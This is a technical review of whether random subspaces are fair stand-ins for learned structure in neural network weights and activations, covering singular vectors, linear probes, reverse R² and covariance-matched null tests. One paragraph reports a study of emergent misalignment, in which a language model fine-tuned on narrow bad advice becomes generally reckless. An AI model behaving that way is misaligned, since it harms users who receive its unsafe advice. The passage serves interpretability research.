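The singular value decomposition of a weight matrix gives a set of perpendicular input directions, called right singular vectors, and the amount the matrix amplifies each one, called its singular value. The distribution of a Gaussian matrix is rotation invariant, so each of these vectors is uniformly random and the k most amplified ones span a uniformly random subspace, though training may change this.

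Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices in trained image classifiers with random unit vectors. The entries of a uniformly random unit vector in m dimensions approximately follow a normal distribution with variance 1/m. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, the entries of most singular vectors were indistinguishable from this distribution, but those of the vectors with the largest singular values were not. The gaps between neighbouring singular values also matched the prediction for random matrices, in this network and in larger ones such as AlexNet and VGG19. Thamm and colleagues describe the trained weights as a random bulk left over from initialisation plus a low-rank part that training added.

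Their test covers only a vector's coordinates, so a vector that passes can still align with the data. Thamm and colleagues give an extreme case in which a student network learns to copy a teacher with random weights. A perfect student's weights look entirely random, even though they contain everything the student has learned.

The random-looking singular vectors are not independent of the learned ones, because singular vectors must be perpendicular to one another. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that the random-looking vectors fit the normal distribution better than truly random ones should. The entries of the leading vectors can have an average far from zero, and the remaining vectors must be perpendicular to them, which pushes the average of their own entries towards zero. The normality test's average p-value is 0.5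 for random vectors and 0.74 for random vectors whose entries average exactly zero. Adding a rank-10 matrix to a purely Gaussian one produces the same effect.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the right singular vectors of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama with the principal directions of the activations entering each matrix. In one BERT feedforward matrix, vectors at both ends of the spectrum had a cosine above 0.5 with some principal direction, while the best match for a random vector in 768 dimensions would be about 0.12. Vectors in the middle of the spectrum overlapped much less. In Pythia and Llama, the matrices that combine the outputs of the attention heads stayed close to the random prediction and showed no notable alignment.

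The alignment comes from training. In Pythia, it was absent at the start and had appeared among the largest singular values after 1,000 updates, but it appeared among the smallest only late in pretraining. Removing small singular values made the models' predictions worse, and removing them after fine-tuning did serious damage. A matrix may therefore barely amplify a direction because training suppressed it.

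*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) counts the singular values that are too large for a random matrix in the attention layers of 11 transformers. In LLaMA-2-7B, it classes an average of 1,519 of each query matrix's 4,096 singular values as outliers, and these hold 88 percent of the sum of the squared singular values. The threshold seems much too low. The paper estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value, and for a square matrix, the usual formula then puts the threshold at only twice that median. A purely Gaussian matrix of this size would have about 1,290 singular values whose squares exceed the threshold, and they would hold 72 percent of the sum. The trained matrices do depart from randomness, but far less than a count of 1,519 outliers would suggest.

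Removing all the outlier singular values from Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy to near guessing on three benchmarks, but these values hold most of the weights' squared size, so the drop is weak evidence about whether they are random. Removing values below the threshold is more informative. In LLaMA-3-8B, deleting about 219 random-looking singular values out of 1,024 in each layer's value matrix lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam from 66 to 25 percent, the level of guessing. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023), however, reports that earlier networks lost no accuracy when researchers deleted the random-looking values. In transformers, at least, a random-looking component can be essential, perhaps because later layers have learned to use the directions set at initialisation.

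Attention weights, like activations, also have preferred coordinates. In LLaMA-2-7B, the attention output matrices of all 32 layers write unusually strongly to coordinate 1,512 of the residual stream. Independent random orientations would almost never favor the same coordinate in every layer.

Comparisons between matrices also provide evidence against independence. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear maps can predict some heads' vectors from those of other heads after pretraining, but not at initialisation. Within a layer, exact prediction for every input requires the two heads to read the same subspace. Two independent 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of only 4 out of 128. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,200 models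 have similar leading weight subspaces. The collection includes 500 sets of small weight adjustments to Mistral-7B, whose similarity could be partly due to their shared starting network.

### Fixed random readouts during training

In the projection experiments, a classifier learned to use the random dimensions. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) removed that step in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*. They drew 256 Gaussian directions and recorded how strongly the activation along each one correlated with a property of the input. These passive probes stayed fixed throughout training, so any change in the correlation came from the representation.

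Chandrasekhar and Melnyk trained five networks on each of three tasks: estimating the orientation of surfaces in photographs of rooms, classifying small photographs, and filling in the missing centre of small ones. The property was eventual difficulty, the fully trained network's error on each example. They also fitted an ordinary ridge probe to this property at each stage.

For the passive probes, the random model predicts that a random direction's squared correlation with the property should average 1/d of the best probe's if the activations are isotropic. The table compares this prediction with the results at the end of training, using the ridge probe as the best probe. All correlations are squared and in percent.

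| Task | d | Ridge probe | Predicted for a random direction | Passive probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface orientation | 128 | 18.7 | 0.15 | 2.58 |
| Classification | 192 | 18.9 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Filling in images | 192 | 20.1 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The classification results come closest to the random prediction. During training, the squared correlation rose from 1.1 to 18.9 percent for the ridge probe, but only from 0.19 to 0.23 percent for the passive probes. The network came to encode difficulty in a way that a fitted probe could detect but a typical random direction could not.

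For surface orientation, the passive probes did about 17 times better than the prediction. Difficulty must therefore be related to the high-variance directions, which dominate random mixtures. The same was true before training, when the passive probes had a squared correlation of 1.8 percent.

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk repeated the measurements after removing every direction that the network's output layer uses. For filling in images, the passive probes' squared correlation rose to 0.86 percent, so the remaining directions also carry information about difficulty. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk suggest that the training objective may matter, because a network trained on squared error only needs to predict an average and is not directly rewarded for representing its own uncertainty. The two tasks on small photographs are fairly comparable because they used the same kind of network and the same images.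 But one measures difficulty for a whole image and the other for a single patch, so the objective may not be the only cause of the difference.

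## Learned subspaces that follow the high-variance directions

A uniformly random k-dimensional subspace holds k/d of the activations' total variance on average, even when the activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A learned subspace can hold much more or much less. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units and unit j has variance 1/j. The first ten units hold 56 percent of the total variance and the last ten hold 2 percent, compared with an average of 10 percent for a random ten-dimensional subspace.

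The captured fraction of a target can differ from k/d in the same way. If training makes the first ten units the relevant subspace, that subspace captures all of a target that depends only on those units and none of a target that depends only on the others. Under the random model, the subspace would capture about 10 percent of each target.

Trained networks have very unequal variances. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that the 60 strongest principal components held 71 percent of the variance in ResNet-18's 512 dimensions and 59 percent in EfficientNet-B0's 1,280. Random subspaces of that size would hold 12 and 5 percent. In Pythia language models, Njaradi and colleagues found that the variances of the principal components fall off roughly as a power of their rank, as in the example above. Bell's comparisons of texts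 in language models also suggest very unequal variances.

None of this shows where a probe's target lies. That requires comparing the activations with known properties of the inputs.

### Predicting the activations from the properties

Kutluozen and colleagues compare a linear probe's usual score, the forward R², with a reverse R². The forward R² is the share of a property's variance that the probe predicts from the activations. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear function of the properties predicts.

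The forward and reverse R² can differ greatly. Suppose a representation consists of k uncorrelated properties with variance 1 and M unrelated coordinates with variance s². A probe recovers every property exactly, so the forward R² is 1, while the reverse R² is k/(k + s²M). With two properties and 98 other coordinates, the reverse R² is 2 percent if all variances are equal, which is k/d. It rises to 67 percent if the other coordinates have variance 0.01 and falls to 0.5 percent if they have variance 4.

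The random model also predicts the reverse R². If the directions that carry k uncorrelated properties are uniformly random in whitened coordinates, the reverse R² averages k/d times the average forward R², whatever the covariance of the activations.

Linear functions of k properties vary in at most k directions, so the reverse R² also can't exceed the share of variance in the k strongest principal components. Kutluozen and colleagues call this share the ceiling. Their third measure, spectral concentration, rescales those k components to equal variance and averages the share of each one that the properties predict. It measures how well the properties predict the strongest directions, regardless of how much variance those directions hold.

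### Why probes succeed on untrained networks

An untrained layer can have a high forward R². Many smooth properties of an input equal an average of simple random features, each multiplied by a suitable coefficient. A layer with d random units contains d draws of those features, so a probe can approximate the average with a sample mean, and its squared error shrinks like 1/d. Kutluozen and colleagues give kK²R²/(εδ) as a sufficient number of units, where K bounds the size of the features, R measures the complexity of the properties, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The argument proves that good probe weights exist but does not give the number of examples needed to find them.

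A simulation tested this with two properties drawn uniformly from a square. Cosines of random linear combinations of the two values gave 256 inputs, which passed through a two-layer ReLU network. Without training, the forward R² came close to 1 at a width of about 100 units, but the reverse R² was only about 0.2 at 1,024 units.

Kutluozen and colleagues then trained the same network, together with a linear readout, to output the two numbers. The forward R² was 1.000 with or without weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. But the reverse R² was 0.99 with weight decay and 0.78 without it, probably because low-variance directions need large readout weights. To scale a signal with a standard deviation of 0.1 up to 1, the readout needs a weight of 10, which adds 100 times as much to a squared penalty as a weight of 1. Weight decay therefore favours placing the properties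 along high-variance directions. In the network trained with weight decay, two principal components held 99.6 percent of the variance.

However, the untrained network is a poor example of a random subspace. Its reverse R² of 0.2 is about 100 times k/d (2/1,024) and is close to the maximum possible, because the network's two strongest components account for only 25 percent of the variance. A linear function of the two numbers explains 25 percent of the variance of the 256 inputs, so the untrained network may just be preserving a relationship already present in the inputs.

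The information an untrained network passes on depends on what varies most in its input. In a test with drawings of a single face, probes on an untrained vision transformer recovered the face's position, size and skin colour with an R² above 0.85. They reached at most 0.23 for eye shape, mouth shape and eye colour, which affect few pixels. On the trained transformer, probes for these features reached 0.67 to 0.99.

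### Six vision transformers

For their main test, Kutluozen and colleagues generated scenes with four people and two animals, in two drawing styles. Probes predicted 12 numbers, the two position coordinates of each figure. The table gives results in percent for six vision transformers before and after training. The last column is the random model's prediction for the reverse R².

| Model | d | Forward R², trained / untrained | Reverse R², trained / untrained | Random prediction, trained / untrained |
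|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 384 | 86 / 45 | 25.7 / 2.3 | 2.7 / 1.4 |
| DINOv3-B | 768 | 91 / 66 | 18.8 / 2.3 | 1.4 / 1.0 |
| DINOv3-L | 1,024 | 91 / 74 | 16.9 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 0.9 |
| DINOv2-B | 768 | 91 / 58 | 22.4 / 2.8 | 1.4 / 0.9 |
| DeiT-B | 768 | 89 / 55 | 18.6 / 2.0 | 1.4 / 0.9 |
| CLIP-B | 768 | 87 / 45 | 17.4 / 2.0 | 1.4 / 0.7 |

The trained networks exceed the random prediction by a factor of 10 to 16, and the untrained ones by a factor of two or three. The positions also account for much more of the variance in the strongest directions after training. In DINOv3-B, training raises the spectral concentration from 0.03 to 0.26. But even in the trained networks, the positions account for only 26 to 38 percent of the ceiling, so most of the variance in the strongest directions comes from something else.

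Within the DINOv3 family, larger models allow slightly better decoding of the positions, but the positions account for a smaller share of the models' variance. The share predicted for a random subspace falls even faster as d grows, so by this measure the largest model is the least like a random subspace.

The comparison with untrained transformers may overstate what training adds. A linear probe on the images themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, has a forward R² of 0.995 and a reverse R² of 0.17, about the same as several of the trained transformers. An untrained ResNet-50 also decodes the positions slightly better than a trained one, at 0.95 against 0.93. Training may therefore preserve a relationship in the images that an untrained transformer loses.

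Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other. For DINOv3-B, using activations averaged over the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. They regard this transfer as their strongest sign of learned structure. Training improved transfer in most of the transformers, but the untrained CLIP-B transferred almost as well as the trained one (0.31 against 0.34), and the untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one.

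The results on real photographs are similar. For 40 attributes of celebrity faces, DINOv3-B had a reverse R² of 0.07 before training and 0.17 after. Under the random model, it would be at most 40/768, or about 0.05.

### When decodability and variance come apart

On simpler images, training can raise the forward R² and lower the reverse R². The next table gives results for DINOv3-B on three collections of images that each show one object against a plain background. The participation ratio measures the effective number of dimensions, from 1 when a single direction holds all the variance to d when all variances are equal.

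| Images | Number of properties | Forward R², trained / untrained | Reverse R², trained / untrained | Participation ratio, trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 4.4 / 1.9 |
| 3D Shapes | 8 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 8.7 / 3.8 |
| MPI3D | 4 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 19.8 / 3.1 |

The untrained activations vary along only a few strong directions. On dSprites, the five properties predict most of that variation, but the probe does poorly because so few directions can't represent five separate properties well. Training adds directions, and the probe then recovers more of each property, while the properties explain less of the total variation.

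Position, size and colour account for much of the pixel variation in such plain images. On 3D Shapes, the shrunken images have a reverse R² of 0.84. An untrained network can therefore have a high reverse R² if its representation stays close to its input, so a high value does not show that a network has learned these properties.

In CLIP-B, by contrast, training raised the reverse R² on dSprites and MPI3D but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.15 on 3D Shapes. The comparisons also depend on how the experimenters encode the properties, for instance whether they represent an angle as one number or as a sine and a cosine. This choice changed the sign of the difference between trained and untrained networks in two of the six combinations of network and dataset.

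These collections have the clearest gap between decodability and variance, but the reverse R² of the trained networks is still well above the random prediction. For five properties in 768 dimensions, the random model predicts a reverse R² of at most 0.007 on average, while trained DINOv3-B reaches 0.09 on dSprites. An individual property could still lie along low-variance directions, because the reverse R² covers all the properties together.

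### Probes limited to the leading directions

Wang and Zhang compared high-variance directions with random ones. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, gave some of them wrong labels, and trained logistic regression probes on frozen image networks. Each probe could use either the highest-variance principal components, chosen without the labels, or a uniformly random subspace.

The class averages differ mostly along the 40 strongest components, which held 98.5 to 98.9 percent of their squared distances from the overall average. A random 40-dimensional subspace would capture 8 percent in the two networks with 512 dimensions and 3 percent in EfficientNet-B0, so the random model underestimates the share for these targets by a factor of 12 to 32.

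The table gives accuracies in percent on correctly labelled test images. In every column but the first, 40 percent of the training labels were wrong.

| Network | Correct labels, all directions | All directions | Random subspace | Leading directions | All directions, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.6 | 64.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| VGG-16 | 80.7 | 60.4 | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
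| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 85.0 | 85.9 |

Random subspaces provided between half and three quarters of the improvement, so part of the benefit comes from giving the probe fewer weights with which to fit wrong labels. The rest depends on which directions the subspace contains.

For the probes in the final column, Wang and Zhang kept all directions but used 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose the strength of the penalty on squared weights. In every noisy setting, this did better than dropping directions. The penalty shrinks the weights on weak directions most, so its effect is similar to dropping them but more gradual. Wang and Zhang therefore present their method as a diagnostic, not as a way to handle bad labels.

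Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, looked for the directions that carry depth, the distance from the camera to each point in a photograph. They trained linear probes on activations from four layers of a vision transformer, 4,096 numbers in all, and found the directions that the probes weighted most heavily. They projected the activations onto those directions and ran the original probe on the result. For a transformer called MAE, 32 directions preserved over 98 percent of the probe's accuracy. DINOv2, whose original probe was much more accurate, needed at least 64. With random subspaces of the same size, accuracy collapsed.

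This contrast is weak evidence about how depth lies relative to a random subspace. Projecting onto 32 random directions out of 4,096 multiplies each of the probe's scores by 0.008 on average, and Zhou and colleagues did not refit the probe to correct for that. The chosen directions also come from the probe's weights, so they need not have high variance. The leading directions hardly changed when the probes started from different random weights, which is better evidence of structure. In DINOv2, the similarity between the resulting subspaces was above 0.93 for up to 16 directions, whereas the weaker directions varied from run to run.

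The number of directions needed also changes with network depth. In probes of single DINOv2 layers, eight directions did almost as well as the full probe up to layer 11 but fell behind it in later layers.

### Targets in weak directions

There is little direct evidence of targets in low-variance directions, but Wang and Zhang's probes provide some. With correct labels, their probes of ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 did best using all directions, so the low-variance ones held some useful information. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, dropping low-variance directions did not help when 20 percent of the labels were wrong, and it gained only 4.3 percentage points when 60 percent were wrong. Separating more classes probably takes more directions, including some with low variance.

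A regularised probe can miss information in low-variance directions. Kutluozen and colleagues measured a forward R² of 0.33 for positions in the untrained DINOv3-B with a fixed ridge penalty, and 0.66 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation. The untrained activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained ones, so reading them required larger weights, which the fixed penalty suppressed. A fixed penalty can also suppress the weights needed to read a single low-variance direction in a trained network.

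### A model with one dominant direction

Njaradi and colleagues replace the uniformly random subspace with one that depends on data. In their model, pretraining means finding the top k principal components of N unlabelled examples in d dimensions. The unlabelled data have variance λ along one direction u and variance 1 along every direction orthogonal to u. A least-squares probe then uses those k components to learn a target w from n labelled examples, which have their own dominant direction q.

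The error formula contains three cosines. The cosine between w and u measures how relevant the pretraining data are to the target, the cosine between u and q measures how well the pretraining and labelled data match, and the cosine between w and q measures how much of the target lies along the labelled data's dominant direction.

The unlabelled data look the same after any rotation that leaves u fixed. The learned subspace is therefore random in every respect except its relationship to u. If ρ is the cosine between w and u, and a is the captured fraction of u, then in large dimensions the captured fraction of w is

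ρ²a + (1 − ρ²)k/d.

When a single direction u dominates, the captured fraction for a target perpendicular to u still follows the k/d law, so it is no lower than under the random model. It can fall below k/d only if the variances also differ among the remaining directions, as in the 100-unit example.

How large a is depends on the amount of unlabelled data. The strongest principal component is informative about u only if λ exceeds 1 + √(d/N), the threshold behind the doubts about Bell's small samples. Above it, the squared cosine between that component and u approaches

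(1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1)), where γ = d/N.

With 1,000 dimensions and λ = 5, pretraining needs more than 62 examples before the learned direction starts to align with the high-variance direction. The squared cosine between the two is 0.11 with 100 examples, 0.75 with 1,000 and 0.97 with 10,000.

Below the threshold, any fixed number of leading components captures almost none of u when d is large. A subspace that includes a fixed share of all the dimensions can still capture more of u than a random subspace of the same size. For example, with 1,000 dimensions and 500 examples, the threshold is 2.41, so λ = 2 is below it. The 500-dimensional span of the examples still captures two thirds of u, compared with half for a random subspace.

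### Missing signal, leaked signal and variance

Njaradi and colleagues divide the error in the probe's weights into three parts. One is the missing signal, the part of w that the probe can't recover, either because it lies outside the learned subspace or because there are too few labelled examples to determine it.

The leaked signal arises when the dominant direction q lies partly inside the subspace and partly outside. The activations inside are then correlated with those outside, so the probe's weights on the inside activations also reflect effects of the outside ones. In the film review example, when the first two activations have a correlation of 0.9 and the probe doesn't have access to the second, its weight on the first becomes 1.32 instead of 0.6. Leakage therefore increases the error in the weights but reduces the error in predictions, as long as new inputs have the same correlation.

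The variance term comes from label noise and from the part of the lost signal that the visible activations can't predict. As with isotropic activations, it is proportional to k/(n − k) when k < n.

For k below n, the three parts combine into a formula for the probe's prediction error that has the same form as the isotropic one, L + (v + L)k/(n − k), where v is the variance of the label noise. The only change is that L is now the part of the lost signal that the visible activations can't predict.

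The next table applies the theory to the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, 200 labelled examples and a noise variance of 0.25. There are also 1,000 unlabelled examples, and both datasets have a variance of 5 along the same direction. Errors are percentages of the target's variance, so a probe that always predicts zero has an error of 100.

| Directions the probe can use | Target along the dominant direction | Target perpendicular to it |
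|---|---|---|
| Strongest component | 6 | 101 |
| 50 strongest components | 9 | 135 |
| 50 random directions | 107 | 135 |
| All 1,000 | 26 | 86 |

The learned subspace is no better than a random one for the perpendicular target, and the results match those for isotropic data. For the aligned target, the random model overestimates the error by a factor of twelve.

### How many directions to keep

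The best number of directions depends on how much unlabelled and labelled data there is. If unlabelled data are scarce, the principal components are unreliable, and the probe does best with all directions. If unlabelled data are plentiful and labelled data scarce, it does best with very few. With enough labelled examples, it can again use all or nearly all of them. In part of the middle range, Njaradi and colleagues find that one more unlabelled example reduces the error more than one more labelled example.

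With fewer labelled examples than dimensions, the error has one low point at small k and another at large k. As the amount of data changes, the optimum can jump from one to the other. With more labelled examples than dimensions, the condition is easier to state. When unlabelled data are unlimited, dropping the weakest directions makes the probe worse only if

n > d(1 + v/((1 − ρ²)|w|²)).

For a target perpendicular to u, this is essentially the threshold at which adding random directions starts to help. In the example, that takes 1,250 labelled examples. If 90 percent of the target's squared length lies along u, it takes 3,500. If the target lies entirely along u, no number of labelled examples is enough, because every other direction adds only noise.

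With a ridge penalty, dropping directions helps in fewer cases. This agrees with Wang and Zhang's finding that a well-chosen penalty makes dropping them unnecessary.

### Tests on autoencoders and language models

Njaradi and colleagues tested the theory on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. They varied the width of that layer and compared the best width for a later probe with the theory's prediction. For linear autoencoders, the two differed on average by 7 percent of the number of dimensions, about the same as in simulations that used principal components directly. For nonlinear autoencoders, the difference was 16 percent, and it became small only when there were about three times as many unlabelled examples as dimensions. When the variances followed a power law, the boundaries between the regimes moved but the overall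 pattern stayed the same.

The language-model experiments used Pythia, whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. The principal components came from the models' representations of pretraining text, and the probes classified the sentiment of film reviews. With 2,000 labelled reviews, probes on copies that had trained for longer did best with fewer components, but with much larger labelled sets, probes did best with nearly all the components. Adding wrong labels reduced the best number of components, as the theory predicts. These patterns were broadly similar across nine language tasks and two model sizes, 70 million and 410 million parameters.

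This is weaker support than the autoencoder results. Njaradi and colleagues use training time as a stand-in for the amount of unlabelled data, but longer training also changes the representation, whereas in the theory more data only improves the estimate of a fixed direction. They also report that choosing the number of components matched or beat using the full representation, which would be expected because the full representation was one of the options.

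With only about 100 labelled reviews, the best number of components was again high and varied between runs, although the theory would favour very few if the target were well aligned with the strongest directions in the pretraining text. Njaradi and colleagues take this as a sign that sentiment is only weakly aligned with those directions. The evidence is tentative because the results were unstable at such small sample sizes.

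## How to test whether a random subspace is a fair stand-in

A uniformly random subspace can give the right value for one quantity and the wrong value for another, even in the same layer. In GPT-2 Small, Bell's gradient subspace preserved about as much of the distance between texts as a random subspace would, but far more of the network's predictions. A test therefore has to concern one specific quantity, and it needs a null distribution, the range of values that quantity takes by chance under a stated assumption.

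Two null distributions are useful here, and the procedure uses both:

1. Choose the number that matters for the calculation, such as the captured fraction of a target, an overlap or a probe's error.
2. Draw many uniformly random subspaces of the same dimension, each the span of a Gaussian matrix G, and compute the number for each. For captured fractions and overlaps, the exact formulas can replace the simulation.
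3. See where the observed value falls among the random ones.
4. Repeat with covariance-matched subspaces, which are the spans of Σ^(1/2)G, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) stretches the random columns along the directions in which the activations vary most, so the subspace tilts towards those directions but is otherwise random. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (2026) drew 1,000 such subspaces and used the fraction whose alignment was lower than the observed value as a p-value.

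If the observed value fits the uniform null, the random-subspace model is adequate for that value. If it fits only the covariance-matched null, unequal variances are enough to explain the departure from the uniform null. If it fits neither, the subspace is related to something that the covariance does not describe.

A representation can fit the covariance-matched null even if training affected it, because training also shapes the covariance. In Kutluozen and colleagues' small network, weight decay moved the two learned properties into the strongest directions, which would look like chance under this null.

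### An example with ten strong directions

Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions, ten strong ones with variance 50 and 990 weak ones with variance 1. Someone labels each input by a coin flip, averages the activations in each class and subtracts one average from the other. The labels contain no information, so the difference is sampling noise. This noise has the same covariance as the activations, up to scale, so it is about seven times larger along each strong direction than along each weak one. On average, the ten strong directions account for 32 percent of the difference's squared length, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

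Under the uniform null, ten directions hold 1 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44 points. The result for random labels is about 70 standard deviations above that average, so a uniform test would show strong alignment even when nothing has been learned. The covariance-matched null gives the right answer. If the activations are Gaussian, the direction of the class-mean difference has exactly the same distribution as the direction of Σ^(1/2)g, where g is a standard Gaussian vector.

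The length of the difference is better evidence of a real effect than its direction. With 1,000 inputs per class, random labels produce a squared length of 3.0, give or take 0.5. A squared length of 10 would show that the classes really differ, even if an unremarkable 32 percent of it lay along the strong directions.

The same problem affects larger subspaces. A uniformly random ten-dimensional subspace has an average overlap of 0.1 with the ten strong directions, while a covariance-matched one has about 2.7, out of a maximum of 10. Two independent matched subspaces have an average overlap of about 0.76, nearly eight times the uniform value.

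The span of Σ^(1/2)G is a suitable null for differences between averages, but not for every fitted direction. A least-squares probe in effect multiplies the class-mean difference by the inverse of the covariance, which makes its weights larger along weak directions. With random labels and plenty of examples, the ten strong directions account for only about 0.02 percent of the squared length of its weights. Compared with the uniform null, the weights would seem unusually small along the strong directions. It is safer to repeatedly shuffle the labels and refit the probe in exactly the same way, then use the resulting directions as the null.

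### The effective number of dimensions

The participation ratio of this layer is 1,490²/(10 × 50² + 990 × 1²), or about 85. This number, rather than d = 1,000, sets the spread of the cosines between independent activation vectors. Their standard deviation is about 0.10, which is close to 1/√85 = 0.11 and well above the 1/√1000 = 0.03 expected under the uniform model. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) makes the same point about word embeddings, whose cosines have a variance of 1/d after whitening and a larger variance without it. The inverse of the variance gives an effective dimension.

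*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the uniform formula for isotropic vectors and treats cosines beyond three standard deviations as significant. In the example, that threshold would be 0.095, and more than a third of unrelated pairs would exceed it.

However, replacing d with the participation ratio does not make every formula accurate. With d = 85, the k/d law predicts that ten directions contain 12 percent of a random class-mean difference, but the ten strong directions contain 32 percent and ten weak ones contain 0.7 percent.

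The covariance also has to be estimated from enough examples. In this layer, the participation ratio is 85, but an estimate from 100 examples gives about 46, and one from 2,000 gives about 82. A null drawn from an estimate with too few examples is therefore more concentrated than the real activations. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) checks for this by testing whether a matched null reproduces the participation ratio of the data. When examples are scarce, Quigley blends the estimated covariance with an isotropic one, although this makes the null too isotropic if the true variances are unequal.

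### Findings that depend on the choice of null

Quigley used covariance-matched nulls to test several claims about the geometry of 300-dimensional word embeddings. An estimator of local dimension gave 26 to 27 for two widely used embeddings and 61 to 71 for Gaussian samples with the same covariance, so covariance alone does not explain the low dimension. Quigley also tested a measure of how tree-like the distances are. Researchers had treated low values of this measure as evidence that data suit a hyperbolic geometry, but the embeddings' values were within two standard deviations of the null.

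Replacing a GPT-2 activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Earlier work had called these reconstruction errors pathological. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead moved activations along the difference between two random Gaussian vectors with the activations' covariance. In layer 6, this changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction did, though the match varied between layers. Differences between real activations had almost the same effect as the Gaussian ones, so the covariance accounted for most of the gap.

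A matched null can also reveal a departure that the uniform null would miss. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded from neurons in two monkeys before and during arm movements. The ten leading directions of activity during movement captured almost none of the variance during preparation. With 127 neurons, a uniformly random ten-dimensional subspace would capture only 8 percent, so a low value alone would not be surprising. But random subspaces matched to the data's covariance captured more than the observed ones did, which suggests that the brain keeps the two kinds of activity in different subspaces.

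A large multiple of the uniform value can be hard to interpret. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied why training a language model on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave generally. For each of four topics, Nadaf found the four directions that best separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. The average overlap between topics was 51 percent of the maximum, 657 times the uniform value of 4/5,120. But the directions that separate styles of writing overlapped by 80 percent, more than 1,000 times the uniform value, so the multiple does not show that persona is special. Nadaf's direct comparison of the two is more informative, with about 82 percent of the shared persona subspace lying outside the shared style subspace.

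### When to whiten first

Whitening turns the covariance-matched null into the uniform one, because multiplying Σ^(1/2)G by Σ^(−1/2) gives back G. Both tests use the same random subspaces, but angles measured after whitening weight every direction equally. Whitened coordinates suit an unregularised probe, while the original coordinates are better for a ridge probe or for studying the effect of adding a vector of a given length to the activations.

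Whitening amplifies weak directions, including those that contain mostly noise. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared BERT models trained from different random starts, using a measure based on canonical correlations, which involves whitening. Layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. Linear CKA emphasises strong directions and can miss changes in weak ones. Ding and colleagues deleted the weakest principal components of BERT's last layer, and had to remove 97 percent of them before the CKA distance from the original exceeded the distance between training runs. By then, a probe's accuracy on sentiment had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

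### Comparing two probes

The ordinary cosine between two probes' weight vectors can be misleading when the variances are unequal. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity between weight vectors u and v is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance of the data on which one wants to compare the probes. This is simply the correlation between their scores. In the ten-direction layer, suppose both probes give weight 0.6 to a strong direction, while one gives 0.8 and the other −0.8 to a weak one. Their ordinary cosine is −0.28, but their scores have a correlation of 0.93.

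Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) used this measure in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* to study how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another. They compared that probe with a reference probe trained on the second dataset, and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The table gives the share of the variation in AUROC that a linear fit to each measure explains.

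| Model and task | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama 70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama 8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Ying and colleagues also explain why the relationship between AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine is nearly linear. Let s be the distance between the class averages of a probe's scores, measured in within-class standard deviations. If the classes are equally common and the scores within each class are Gaussian, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the best probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). As s grows, both rise and level off at similar rates, so a plot of one against the other is almost a line. For s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and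 the cosine is 0.45; for s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71.

The line explains less of the variation, 79 percent, if the reference probe is a difference of class means instead of a logistic regression. It explains 83 percent if Σ is the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance. Rare classes and poorly separable ones also weaken the relationship in simulations. The method also requires labelled data from the second dataset, so it cannot predict how a probe will transfer to a task without labels.

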